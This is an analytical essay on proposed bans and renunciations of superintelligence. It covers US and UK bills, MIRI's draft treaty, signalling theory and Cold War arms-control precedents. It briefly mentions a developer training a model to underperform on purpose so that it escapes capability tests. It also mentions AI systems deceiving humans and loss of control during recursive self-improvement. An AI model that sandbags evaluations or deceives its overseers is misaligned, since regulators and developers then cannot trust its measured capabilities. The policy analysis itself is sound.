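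It still matters which people the system must surpass. A model could beat the average adult at most mental tasks years before it beat the best specialist in each field. The 2025 Statement avoids this difficulty by requiring a system to outperform all humans, but the sponsors' summaries refer only to "human" performance. Somebody would also have to choose the tasks. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the proposal naive about how complex benchmarking is and worries that it would leave room for authoritarians to game the rules. He does not say how, but a government could run the tests strictly for companies it disliked and loosely for the rest. A developer could also try to evade the ban by training a model to do badly on the chosen tests.

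Much of this argument has little practical effect, because the bill would ban any system that showed one of the precursor traits, however far it was from superintelligence. Schlangen's case against the bill rests on this. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, and both abilities are precursor traits. Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw the AI that leading laboratories develop now.

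Schlangen supports the point about research with an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen accepts that people could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But the bill also covers a capacity to "automate" the process, and "greatly" does not apply to that word.

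This textual argument is good, though perhaps not conclusive. A court could take "automate the process of research and development" to mean the whole process, which would exclude a model that writes code while people choose the experiments. A company facing dissolution would certainly argue for that reading. The trait of deceiving humans looks harder to limit. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one, so if the capacity to deceive is enough, the clause covers nearly every chatbot. The drafters could fix this by limiting the clause to systems that deceive people without being told to.

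Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Developers often learn what a large model can do only after training it, so an engineer who trains a model bigger than the last one, knowing the last one could hack, is arguably taking that kind of risk. If the law required intent, any company could say it had not meant its model to turn out as it did, and prosecutors would rarely win. That gives the sponsors a reason for the lower standard, but it would put ordinary staff at risk of prison for results they could not confidently predict.

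The sponsors do not appear to have answered Schlangen, but their earlier statements suggest that the bill's breadth is at least partly deliberate. They cited the abilities of today's models as an argument for the bill. They also want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, which would make little sense if no existing system had them. Some people in the industry accept the trade-off. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill, saying that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that people should not gamble on the outcome. Speaking only for himself, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz called a ban on superintelligence a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

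Marcus would keep the new agency and perhaps a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but he objects to a permanent ban that only an act of Congress could undo. He also thinks a ban by one country would leave the United States behind. He prefers language from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which would still allow narrow tools, as well as systems well below the current frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. Developers could build more capable and more general systems only after showing "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight.

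Aguirre's version says who would judge, which the 2025 Statement does not, and puts the burden of proof on the developer. Marcus likes it because it gives companies a high bar to aim for and therefore a reason to do the research. It also has a vague term, "current frontier". This could mean the frontier on the day the law takes effect, which would fix the limit, or the best system at any given time, which would raise the limit with every approval and whenever a foreign laboratory pulls ahead. An American government that adopted the second reading would be letting its rivals' progress loosen its own restrictions, perhaps without intending to.

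### A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement

In November 2026 Casar began to promote a narrower bill. He posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on social media. In an interview for the podcast *Machine Gods*, released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" on that subject alone, which he thought might win some Republican support in the new Congress.

The idea has some advantages over the full act. It concerns one activity, so nobody has to decide whether a model is cleverer than people in most domains. It would also take effect before a superintelligence existed, when a small lead might turn into a large one. Finally, it sounds temporary, whereas the ban in the full act has no end. Casar told the podcast that AI companies should not be free to pursue recursive self-improvement "until we have better control on the situation".

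When asked how such a ban would work, however, Casar pointed to the full act. According to Schlangen, the act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, and the closest equivalent is the trait of automating or greatly accelerating AI research. A skinny bill that copied this trait would keep the difficulty Schlangen identified. AI programming tools already speed up work at the companies that make them, so lawmakers would have to specify how much acceleration to allow.

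Drafters could define recursive self-improvement as AI research in which people no longer choose the experiments or check the results. A company could comply on paper by having an engineer approve whatever the AI proposed. Drafters could instead cap the share of a laboratory's compute that AI systems may use for experiments of their own design, which inspectors could check against usage records. Either rule would require inspection inside the laboratory. A rival state would find violations even harder to detect, because a laboratory that hands its research over to AI may look the same in satellite images as one that serves millions of chatbot users. A ban on recursive self-improvement is therefore probably harder for other countries to verify than a ban on superintelligence, though easier to pass.

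### The British bill

Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Bill, introduced in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026, would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation" of superintelligent systems, as quoted by Stan (2026) in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

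ControlAI's published draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would also establish "monitoring and control powers". Its first stated purpose is to "achieve and maintain" the effective prevention of superintelligence within the United Kingdom. The word "maintain" suggests a lasting ban. Sobel may have presented a slightly different text.

The bill covers operation as well as development, so a British company could not avoid the ban by using computers in Britain to run a superintelligence built elsewhere. Britain also has more to give up than its size might suggest, since Google DeepMind is based in London. But Google could move the work to California, where the British ban would not apply. A rival would probably care less about the bill's wording than about whether the United States was likely to follow.

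A similar doubt about government laboratories arises in Britain. By long-standing convention, an Act of Parliament does not bind the Crown, meaning the government and its departments, unless it does so expressly or by necessary implication. A British renunciation meant to cover the Ministry of Defence would therefore be safest with a clause expressly binding the Crown.

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law and ask the House of Commons for permission to introduce it. Granting permission does not commit MPs to supporting the bill, and they often do so without a vote. The bill then waits for debate on one of a handful of Fridays each session, behind the bills of members who won a place in an annual ballot. If time runs out before MPs reach a bill, a single member can stop it that day by objecting.

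The second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principles, was due on Friday 13 November. It is unclear whether MPs reached it. Pinsent Masons notes that private members' bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, and this one also lacks the government's support.

The bill has been more useful for gathering support. More than 70 MPs and peers, from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, signed a letter asking the prime minister to support it. Among them were 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also asked the government to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement, and to build "a coalition of the willing". Sobel has called for AI safety to form part of the presidency, arguing that superintelligence is a threat to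 national security.

Sobel also cites a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians, but that larger group supports ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which is a weaker demand than a ban. As reported, neither the letter nor the prohibition requires Britain to wait for the G20 before imposing a ban. The signatories want both a domestic ban and a treaty, and seem to regard the ban as a step towards the treaty.

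### How a treaty would work

A national law can commit only one country to stop. The draft agreement by MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and Barnett is an attempt to work out what two powers that distrust each other would need in order to stop together. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China, in which each party would promise not to carry out forbidden training itself and not to permit it on its territory. The agreement would therefore bind governments directly, which the American bill may not do because it uses the word "person".

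The drafters limit the compute used in training because inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run. They do not try to define superintelligence in a way that inspectors could test. Training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance and accept monitoring, and runs below 10²² would be unrestricted. A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to post-training, which is further training that makes a finished model more capable or useful.

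By common estimates, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so the ceiling falls between GPT-3 and GPT-4. It is a tenth of the American bill's threshold. The drafters set the limits this low largely because training methods keep improving, and they would let the agreement's technical body revise the limits.

To enforce the limits, the parties would monitor chip production, which is feasible while so few factories can make the most advanced chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard processor for AI training from 2023, would have to be in a declared, monitored facility.

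An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, 16 of them would need about a week to reach 10²² operations, the point at which a developer must declare the run. They would need about two years to reach the legal ceiling of 10²⁴, and about 20 years to reach the 10²⁵ of the American bill. Chips rarely run at full speed, so the real times would be longer. An undeclared cluster just under the chip limit could therefore break the declaration rule fairly easily, but it would struggle to break the ceiling. Breaking the ceiling in a month would take about 25 such clusters working together, or one hidden facility with about 400 chips.

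Inspectors would also have to know what declared chips were doing, because the same hardware can train a new model or run an old one. They could monitor power use and network traffic, which differ somewhat between the two activities, or rerun a sample of the declared work to check that it gives the declared result. Governments would worry that these checks could expose military or commercial secrets. Engineers have proposed ways to reduce that risk, but no rival states have tried them at scale.

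The hardest part of the draft is its ban on research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The drafters included it because limits on chips would lose much of their force if researchers found a way to train a dangerous model with a hundredth of the compute. Satellites cannot detect such research, so the draft relies on interviews with researchers, auditors inside the organisations that employ them, protection for whistleblowers, and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. The ban and its enforcement would intrude heavily on scientific freedom, and a state could still cheat with a few dozen skilled researchers in an inconspicuous building, though they would need chips to test their ideas.

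Violators, and countries outside the agreement that pursued superintelligence, would face what the drafters call protective actions. These start with measures such as trade restrictions and could escalate to sabotage and, as a last resort, force. The threat of force might be believable against a small country, but carrying it out against the United States or China would risk nuclear war. Each of those two would therefore keep to the agreement mainly because it knew the other would otherwise resume its own programme.

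The agreement has no fixed end date. The drafters intend it to last until AI development can proceed without the risk of catastrophe, which leaves the parties to judge when that is. A state could withdraw with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to help inspectors certify that it could not build dangerous AI afterwards, and the remaining parties could still act against it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. The MIRI rule makes a renunciation much more durable, which also makes it much harder for a great power to sign.

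Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but warn that new development methods could weaken it. Delay also makes the task harder. Companies have trained many models above the draft's ceiling since GPT-4, and a treaty that stopped new training would not remove those models or what people learned from building them. The drafters want the public to keep access to safe current AI applications, so the parties would also have to decide which existing models qualify.

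### The conditions side by side

| Text | Exit | Reciprocity | Scope | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Statement | Scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in, with no named judge | None mentioned | Superintelligence | None mentioned |
| American bill: ban | None, so Congress would have to repeal it | None apparent; the United States would seek a worldwide ban | Superintelligence, and any system with one of six precursor traits | Domestic monitoring by a new department |
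| American bill: pause | Department fully staffed and rules in place | None apparent | Systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | Charters, advance plans and approval before release |
| Aguirre's wording | Developer gives an independent authority high assurance of control | None mentioned | More capable and general systems than today's | Review by the independent authority |
| Casar's "skinny bill" | "Better control on the situation" | None mentioned | Recursive self-improvement | Not yet specified |
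| British bill | No end date in ControlAI's stated purpose | None apparent; supporters also want a treaty | Development, deployment and operation of superintelligence | Domestic monitoring powers in ControlAI's draft |
| MIRI draft agreement | When AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk; withdrawal takes a year | Coalition led by the United States and China | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | Chip tracking, monitored facilities, inspections and interviews |

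## What theory says a rival can infer from a renunciation

If a state that planned to cheat would also renounce superintelligence, a renunciation does not help a rival judge whether a state is sincere. Political scientists have studied this problem, known as signalling theory, since the Cold War. Most of their work concerns threats, troop movements and arms races, so some of it needs adapting to a promise not to build something.

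### Cheap talk and costly signals

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out an early version of the idea in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). According to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, he distinguished signals, which a state can easily send whatever it intends, from indices, which would take too many resources to fake or are too much a part of what the state is. A minister's promise not to build superintelligence is a signal. A country's lack of large data centres is an index, because foreign officials can see that it could not build superintelligence soon. The United States and China have many data centres, so each would need to give the other different evidence.

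Later writers distinguish cheap talk, a statement the speaker loses nothing by making falsely, from costly signals, acts that a state with hostile intentions would find too expensive to fake. Expense alone does not make an act informative, since a billion dollars for safety research would cost an honest government and a dishonest one the same. Opening every large computing centre to foreign inspectors would be more informative, because an honest government would lose some commercial and military secrets, while a dishonest one would lose its hidden project.

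*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models how an adversary's costless statements, or cheap talk, can still change what other states believe about its intentions. A government takes a risk when it reveals hostile aims, because states that feel threatened can arm, look for new allies or strike first. That risk probably makes threats more believable than reassurances, since nearly every state would like to look harmless.

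### Paying now or paying later

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways a government can make a signal costly. It can sink costs by giving up something it cannot get back, as when it mobilises troops. Or it can tie its hands, so that its leader will be punished for breaking the commitment, usually by voters or political allies. A state renouncing superintelligence could sink costs by dismantling a cluster of chips, or tie its hands by passing a law that it would have to repeal in public.

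In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands. He also noted that the logic against bluffing does not seem to hold in every real case. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) offers one explanation, which is that mobilising an army combines both kinds of signal, since it costs money and also makes victory more likely if war comes. In this model, states can bluff, so a rival should treat a costly act as evidence but not proof.

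The idea of tying hands also fits renunciations less well than threats. A leader who fails to carry out a threat looks weak, but one who abandoned a renunciation would probably claim that the other side had cheated first, and voters afraid of being overtaken might approve. The domestic penalty would then be smallest in the situation that worries a rival most.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) adds instalment costs, which a state commits itself to bearing in the future, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad. Most of the costs of renouncing superintelligence would be of this kind, since every year the state would host inspectors and forgo whatever the forbidden systems might have earned it. Quek points out that a state may stop bearing these costs, so the signal may need some form of hand-tying to support it.

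### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that a state is sincere about renouncing superintelligence. The state's leader then promises in a speech never to build it. The rival believes that 80% of sincere states would make such a speech, and that 60% of insincere ones would too, because making a speech is easy.

Of 100 states like this one, 40 would be sincere and 60 would not. Thirty-two of the sincere states and 36 of the insincere ones would make the speech, so 32 of the 68 states making it, or 47%, would be sincere. The speech therefore raises the rival's estimate that the state is sincere only from 40% to 47%.

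Suppose the state instead opens its computing centres to foreign inspectors. The rival believes that 60% of sincere states would do this, the rest being too protective of their secrets, but only 10% of insincere ones would. Of the same 100 states, 24 of the 40 sincere ones and 6 of the 60 insincere ones would allow inspection, so the rival's estimate that the state is sincere rises to 24 out of 30, or 0.80. Sincere states are less likely to allow inspection than to make a speech, but the rival learns more from inspection because sincere states are six times as likely as insincere ones to allow it.

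How confident the rival needs to be depends on what it stands to gain or lose. Suppose it gains 2 if both sides stop, loses 3 if it stops and the other side does not, and scores 0 if it carries on. If *p* is the probability that the other side's restraint is real, stopping is worthwhile when 2 × *p* is greater than 3 × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 0.60. The rival's estimate of *p* is below 0.60 after the speech and well above it after the inspections.

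But an election is coming, and the rival thinks the policy has only an even chance of surviving it. The probability that the state is sincere and keeps its policy is 0.80 × 0.50, or 0.40. The rival is no more confident than it was before the renunciation, so it carries on with its own programme.

The rival starts and ends at 0.40, but for different reasons. At first it saw a 60% chance that the other government was lying. After the inspections, it sees only a 20% chance of a lie, but a 40% chance that the government is honest and its policy will collapse. It now mostly suspects naivety rather than a ploy. Even certain proof of sincerity would not be enough, because a 50% chance of reversal would hold expected restraint to 0.50, below the 0.60 the rival needs. With sincerity at 0.80, the policy would need a 75% chance of surviving to reach 0.60.

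| What the state does | Sincere states that would do it | Insincere states that would do it | Rival's belief that it is sincere | Expected restraint if the policy has an even chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Makes a speech | 80% | 60% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Opens its computing centres | 60% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The result also depends on the rival's starting estimate. A rival that began at 0.20 would only just reach 0.60 after the inspections, and a more suspicious one would not get there. If 80% of sincere states and 60% of insincere ones would make the speech, refusing to make it would probably lower a rival's estimate from 0.40 to 0.25. This gives a government a reason to make the speech even though it persuades hardly anyone.

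The example also assumes that an open reversal harms a rival as much as secret cheating does, which is too pessimistic. A rival that sees a legislature repeal a law can restart its own work. If the harm to the rival from an open reversal were 1 instead of 3, the policy would need only about a 58% chance of surviving, rather than 75%. A long notice period helps for the same reason, because the rival spends less time behind.

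No state has renounced superintelligence, so there is no record from which to estimate how often insincere states would open their computing centres to inspectors. The 10% figure also depends on inspectors being able to see everything that matters. If a government could keep a secret laboratory elsewhere, more insincere states would admit inspectors to their declared sites, and the inspections would reassure a rival much less.

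### Which conditions answer which doubt

Verification mainly addresses the fear that a renunciation is a ploy. So does including military and intelligence laboratories, since a government that meant to cheat would want to leave those out. Precise wording helps foreign officials recognise a breach. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, recommends that a state taking a one-sided step spell out its scope and limits and show publicly that it has kept its promise, even if nobody believes it or responds. The study also suggests telling the other side privately first, so that the rival is less likely to dismiss the announcement as a propaganda stunt.

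Doubts about whether a renunciation will last call for different remedies, such as support from the opposition party, a law instead of a decree, or a long notice period for leaving a treaty. An American president can revoke an executive order alone, whereas repealing a statute takes both chambers of Congress and usually the president. The Sanders-Casar ban is written to be permanent, but a foreign government judging whether it would last would want to know how many Republicans had voted for it.

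Some measures help with both doubts. A state that physically destroyed a large share of its chips would show that it was serious, and the next government could not quickly undo the decision. Bidgood and Revill say that a one-sided step is more likely to draw a response if it is costly and hard to reverse. They add that the flexibility that attracts governments to easily reversed steps also brings the risk of a destabilising change of policy. However, few governments would consider destroying chips, because doing so would hurt hospitals, companies and armed forces that use ordinary AI.

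Exit conditions are harder to classify. A vague one, such as the 2025 Statement's "scientific consensus", may make a rival worry both that the renunciation is a ploy and that it will collapse. Letting a judge whom both sides accept decide when the condition is met would reduce both worries, but the renouncing state would give up some control over its own policy.

### Why a reciprocity clause protects and weakens

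A state can protect itself by promising to stop only for as long as its rivals do. This limits its losses if a rival cheats and makes the promise easier to defend to its own public. But the condition also makes the promise easier for an insincere government to make, because it can gain diplomatic credit for the renunciation and then cite a suspicious building in the other country as a reason to resume.

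In the worked example, suppose the state offers inspections with such a clause. The share of sincere states accepting these terms would rise, say from 60% to 70%, but the share of insincere states accepting them might rise from 10% to 35%, since they could expel the inspectors at any time. The rival's belief in the state's sincerity would then rise only to 0.57, just short of what it needs. An unconditional offer is more persuasive because it leaves an honest state more exposed.

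The clause could still be worth having if the rival gets one too. A rival that can quickly resume its own programme loses less if it is cheated. If its loss fell from 3 to 1, it would stop if it put the probability that the first state would keep its promise at just 0.33, and even the speech would be enough if the policy were certain to last. So although the first state's clause weakens its signal, the rival's own clause makes the rival easier to persuade. This is one argument for a treaty with the same exit rights for both sides, provided that inspectors can give each early warning.

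A government that includes an escape clause in its renunciation can reduce the damage to its credibility by deciding in advance what would trigger the clause. If a neutral inspector had to confirm a breach, a government looking for an excuse to leave would find it harder to invent one. A vague condition such as "if our competitors fail to show comparable restraint" would let it leave almost at will.

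### How much to risk first

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd showed that states that distrust each other can gradually reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. By his definition, a trustworthy state would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, restate the fuller model that Kydd published in 2005. Two states play two rounds, and in each they either cooperate or defect. A benign state scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it defects while the other cooperates. A hostile state scores 1 and 2 in those cases. Either type scores −1 if it cooperates while the other defects, and 0 if both defect. In a single round, a benign state should cooperate if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely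 to be benign. If *t* is its level of trust, meaning the probability it gives to the other being benign, its expected score is 2*t* − (1 − *t*) from cooperating and *t* from defecting, and these are equal when *t* is 0.5.

With two rounds, the first can serve as a test, but only if its stakes are moderate. If they are too low, a hostile state will cooperate in the first round to cheat in the second, when more is at stake. If they are too high, a benign state will not dare to cooperate. At moderate stakes, benign states cooperate and hostile ones defect, so each learns whether the other is hostile. Kydd concluded that benign states can find a suitable first step "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

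But the range narrows as trust falls. With the scores above and 25% trust, the first round has to be worth between 50% and 100% as much as the second. With 10% trust, it has to be worth between 20% and 25% as much. Real governments can't measure stakes that finely, and they may also disagree about the size of the second round. In a laboratory test of the model, Yoder and Haynes found that reassurance worked less well than Kydd predicted.

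How much a rival can infer from a renunciation of superintelligence depends on its timing. Renouncing it while it was decades away would have meant giving up almost nothing, so hostile states would have done it too. Renouncing it on the eve of success might mean giving up so much that no state would do it. An intermediate first step might be a one-year limit on the largest training runs, with inspectors checking the logs. A state that was secretly racing would lose valuable time, but an honest state could still catch up if the other side cheated.

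The psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed something similar in 1962, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He wanted one side to break the deadlock of the arms race with a series of small concessions, a method called GRIT (graduated reciprocation in tension reduction). An essay in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) lists his rules. The side that starts should announce each step publicly before taking it, describe it as part of a deliberate policy and invite the other side to respond in kind. It should vary the steps between fields such as science, trade and disarmament, and make later steps riskier only as the other side reciprocates. It should keep going for a considerable time even if the other side doesn't respond.

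That last rule makes Osgood's approach different from a reciprocity clause. The state takes the first step whatever the rival does, so the rival can still learn something about the state from it. Larger steps depend on the rival's response, so the state never risks everything at once. Osgood thought opponents should not be able to predict a step before its announcement, which is in tension with Bidgood and Revill's advice to brief the other side privately. Surprise may attract more attention, but it also gives the rival reason to question the purpose of the offer.

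Osgood's supporters point to 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, and the two countries soon agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban. But these steps left both sides' future options open, and underground tests continued.

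Bidgood, in an earlier article on GRIT, notes that Osgood's 1980 criteria put much more weight on protecting the initiator in case the other side defects. She also cites the scholar Nicholas Wheeler, who objects that small exchanges do not ensure that a state will be trustworthy when the stakes and the temptation to cheat are greater. This objection is serious here because the last step, giving up superintelligence when it is within reach, could be worth more than all the earlier ones together. A patient state that planned to cheat would therefore comply with every earlier step.

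### The unilateral disarmament objection

Critics of a one-sided ban say the rival would carry on and win. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a version of this argument. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It rejects even a voluntary halt by all the great powers, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger the halt, such as hacking and operating without supervision. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would carry on itself. A halt by one country would be even more vulnerable to a rival carrying on.

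The objection is strongest if superintelligence can be controlled, if it would give its owner a large and lasting advantage, and if the rival can build it soon without the renouncing state's chips, research or talent. Most officials in Washington and Beijing probably half-believe all three. The objection is weaker if, as Tegmark proposes, the state keeps competing in everything short of superintelligence.

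One answer, from Miotti, is that an uncontrollable system would harm its builder too. Hendrycks and colleagues partly support this, since they think people who began recursive self-improvement at full speed would most likely lose control of it. But they also expect frightened officials to accept a risk of more than 10% if the alternative is to fall behind. For comparison, when Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

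Another invented example shows why the danger of losing control may not be enough to restrain anyone. Suppose the rival's officials score building superintelligence and controlling it at 10, living under another state's superintelligence at −50, anyone losing control of one at −100, and nobody building one at 0. They expect to win if they race, and they think every builder is equally likely to lose control. If they are sure the other side will build it, they should race however high the risk, because holding back exposes them to the same accident and also to domination. If they are sure the other side has stopped, they should race only if they put the risk below about 9%.

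A shared danger therefore restrains a rival much more once it believes that the other side has stopped. This favours renunciation only if the renunciation is credible and the rival sees the danger too. A rival that doesn't see the danger may build the system anyway. The renouncing state could still fairly say that joining the race would not have saved it, unless its own engineers were more careful than the rival's.

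A domestic ban can also show good faith if it binds government laboratories, if outsiders can check compliance and if a state that meant to cheat would have lost too much by passing it. Prison sentences for company engineers meet none of these conditions by themselves, since a government could close its private laboratories and move their staff into a secret programme. A rival may conclude that the ban was a response to domestic worries about jobs. The rival would then learn little about the state's wider intentions, but it would have less reason to suspect a ploy, and the ban might last longer because it would not depend on how foreigners reacted.

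Supporters of a ban also say that a renunciation can lead to a treaty. Bidgood and Revill find that one-sided measures can lead to reciprocal steps or formal agreements, though often late and indirectly. The usual precedent is the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, which came before the 1972 convention banning them. Bidgood and Revill advise a state to link its step to talks, prepare for them early, and say what it will ask for. A treaty can follow only if the rival wants one and the policy lasts long enough for diplomats to write it.

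A state that has stopped building superintelligence would have nothing left to trade if it had also dismantled its laboratories and lost its researchers. If it kept its chips and staff, it could still offer to make its restraint permanent, or threaten to resume. But the more easily it could resume, the weaker its original signal would be. A government that wanted a treaty might do best to stop at once, keep the means to restart for a fixed period, and say publicly what it would do with them afterwards.

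### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on fear of sabotage instead of trust. They call their proposal "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack if both were certain to be destroyed. If one state tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, because they would fear that the state would either lose control of the superintelligence or use it to dominate them. A state that expected sabotage would not make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this situation, whether or not they recognise it.

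*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of escalation that starts with spying on a developer's messages and staff. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with the training data or the model to make it turn out badly. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants follow, then physical attacks on them, and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI. According to the paper, building underground is unlikely to protect a state, since construction would take three to five times as long and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars.

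For this to keep the peace, each side needs to know what the other would attack and how. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain their escalation ladders, build data centres far from cities and keep chips away from rogue states. They also want inspections, possibly by AI systems that would report only whether a facility was making a forbidden model. The call for inspections weakens their case against a moratorium, which rests partly on the lack of verification. Inspectors who could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary data centre well enough to prevent a mistaken attack could presumably also help to check a mutual halt.

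The proposal has other weak points. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider useful cover for saboteurs, but a government that mistakes sabotage for a software fault won't know it is being deterred. A state also has to detect the bid in time, and a project that copied its model to many sites might survive an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites an April 2025 MIRI critique on the changes the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

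If a state credibly renounced superintelligence, its rivals would no longer need to fear domination by it or an accident in its laboratories, so they would have less reason to attack its data centres. A sincere state would therefore have a selfish motive for admitting inspectors, who could show that its computers were only running ordinary services. But the renunciation would have to convince every state capable of sabotage, since any one of them could attack if it remained suspicious.

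A state that renounced superintelligence might still want to disrupt a rival's project. Keeping the means to do so would partly answer the objection that renunciation is unilateral disarmament, since the rival could not count on finishing first. But it might also look like a ploy, with one state claiming to have stopped while it sabotaged everyone else's work. And if sabotage were so easy that nobody could complete a superintelligence, a state would give up very little by renouncing it, and a rival would learn very little from the renunciation.

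## How earlier renunciations were read abroad

Governments have many times offered to give up weapons or called on everyone to do so. For four such episodes from the Cold War, enough secret papers are now public for historians to compare what one government intended with what its rival believed at the time. The offers also differ in how much the governments making them sacrificed, so they provide a rough check on the theory of costly signals.

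### 1946: ban first or inspect first

On 14 June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, set out the terms in a speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic plant, and would license and inspect the rest. It alone could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to catch cheats. (Dean Ball fears that a superintelligence ban would create a similar sanctioned institution.) The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its own only once this system was working, with penalties that no great power could veto. Baruch thought nobody would trust a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb, because states had already tried "simple renunciation" and it had failed.

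Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), summarised the plan in a secret cable home that evening. Signatories would promise not to use atomic weapons, forbid anyone to make or keep them, and destroy all stocks within three months. A committee would consider policing and sanctions separately. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of what the episode can teach about AI, each state would punish violators under its own laws.

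Each country's plan would have required the other to make the early concessions. Gromyko's would have made the United States destroy its arsenal before anyone had agreed how to check for hidden bombs, while the Soviet Union had no bombs to destroy. Baruch's would have begun with a survey of Soviet uranium, and the United States would have given up little until later. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have walked away early with the information and its bombs.

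American diplomats thought Gromyko's plan was a ploy. Walter Bedell Smith, the ambassador in Moscow, called it "thoroughly disingenuous" in a telegram of 26 June, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946). He thought Moscow wanted to seize the moral leadership and obscure the basic issue of inspection. He suggested offering to discuss control of all weapons, provided that inspectors could go wherever they needed. A Soviet refusal, he thought, would discredit the proposal. The Otago Daily Times' *Soviet's Proposal* (1946) reported that the Dutch diplomat Eelco van Kleffens objected in July that earlier weapons bans had not worked. Gromyko replied in August that the Americans had "greatly exaggerated" the importance of inspection, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*.

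The Soviet archives largely support Smith's account. In October the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, sent Stalin a four-point proposal for disarmament and an atomic ban, asking only for his approval (*Cable Nos. 97-98*, 1946). None of the points mentioned inspection. On 7 November Molotov reported that the American press was "bombarding" the Soviet plan because it lacked international control (*Cable No. 198*, 1946). He proposed a fifth point, creating special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved it two days later. A Soviet scientific adviser had already warned in October that the country's position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether.

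The historian David Holloway, who analysed these cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, cautions that such careful drafting does not mean Stalin thought an agreement possible or desirable. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

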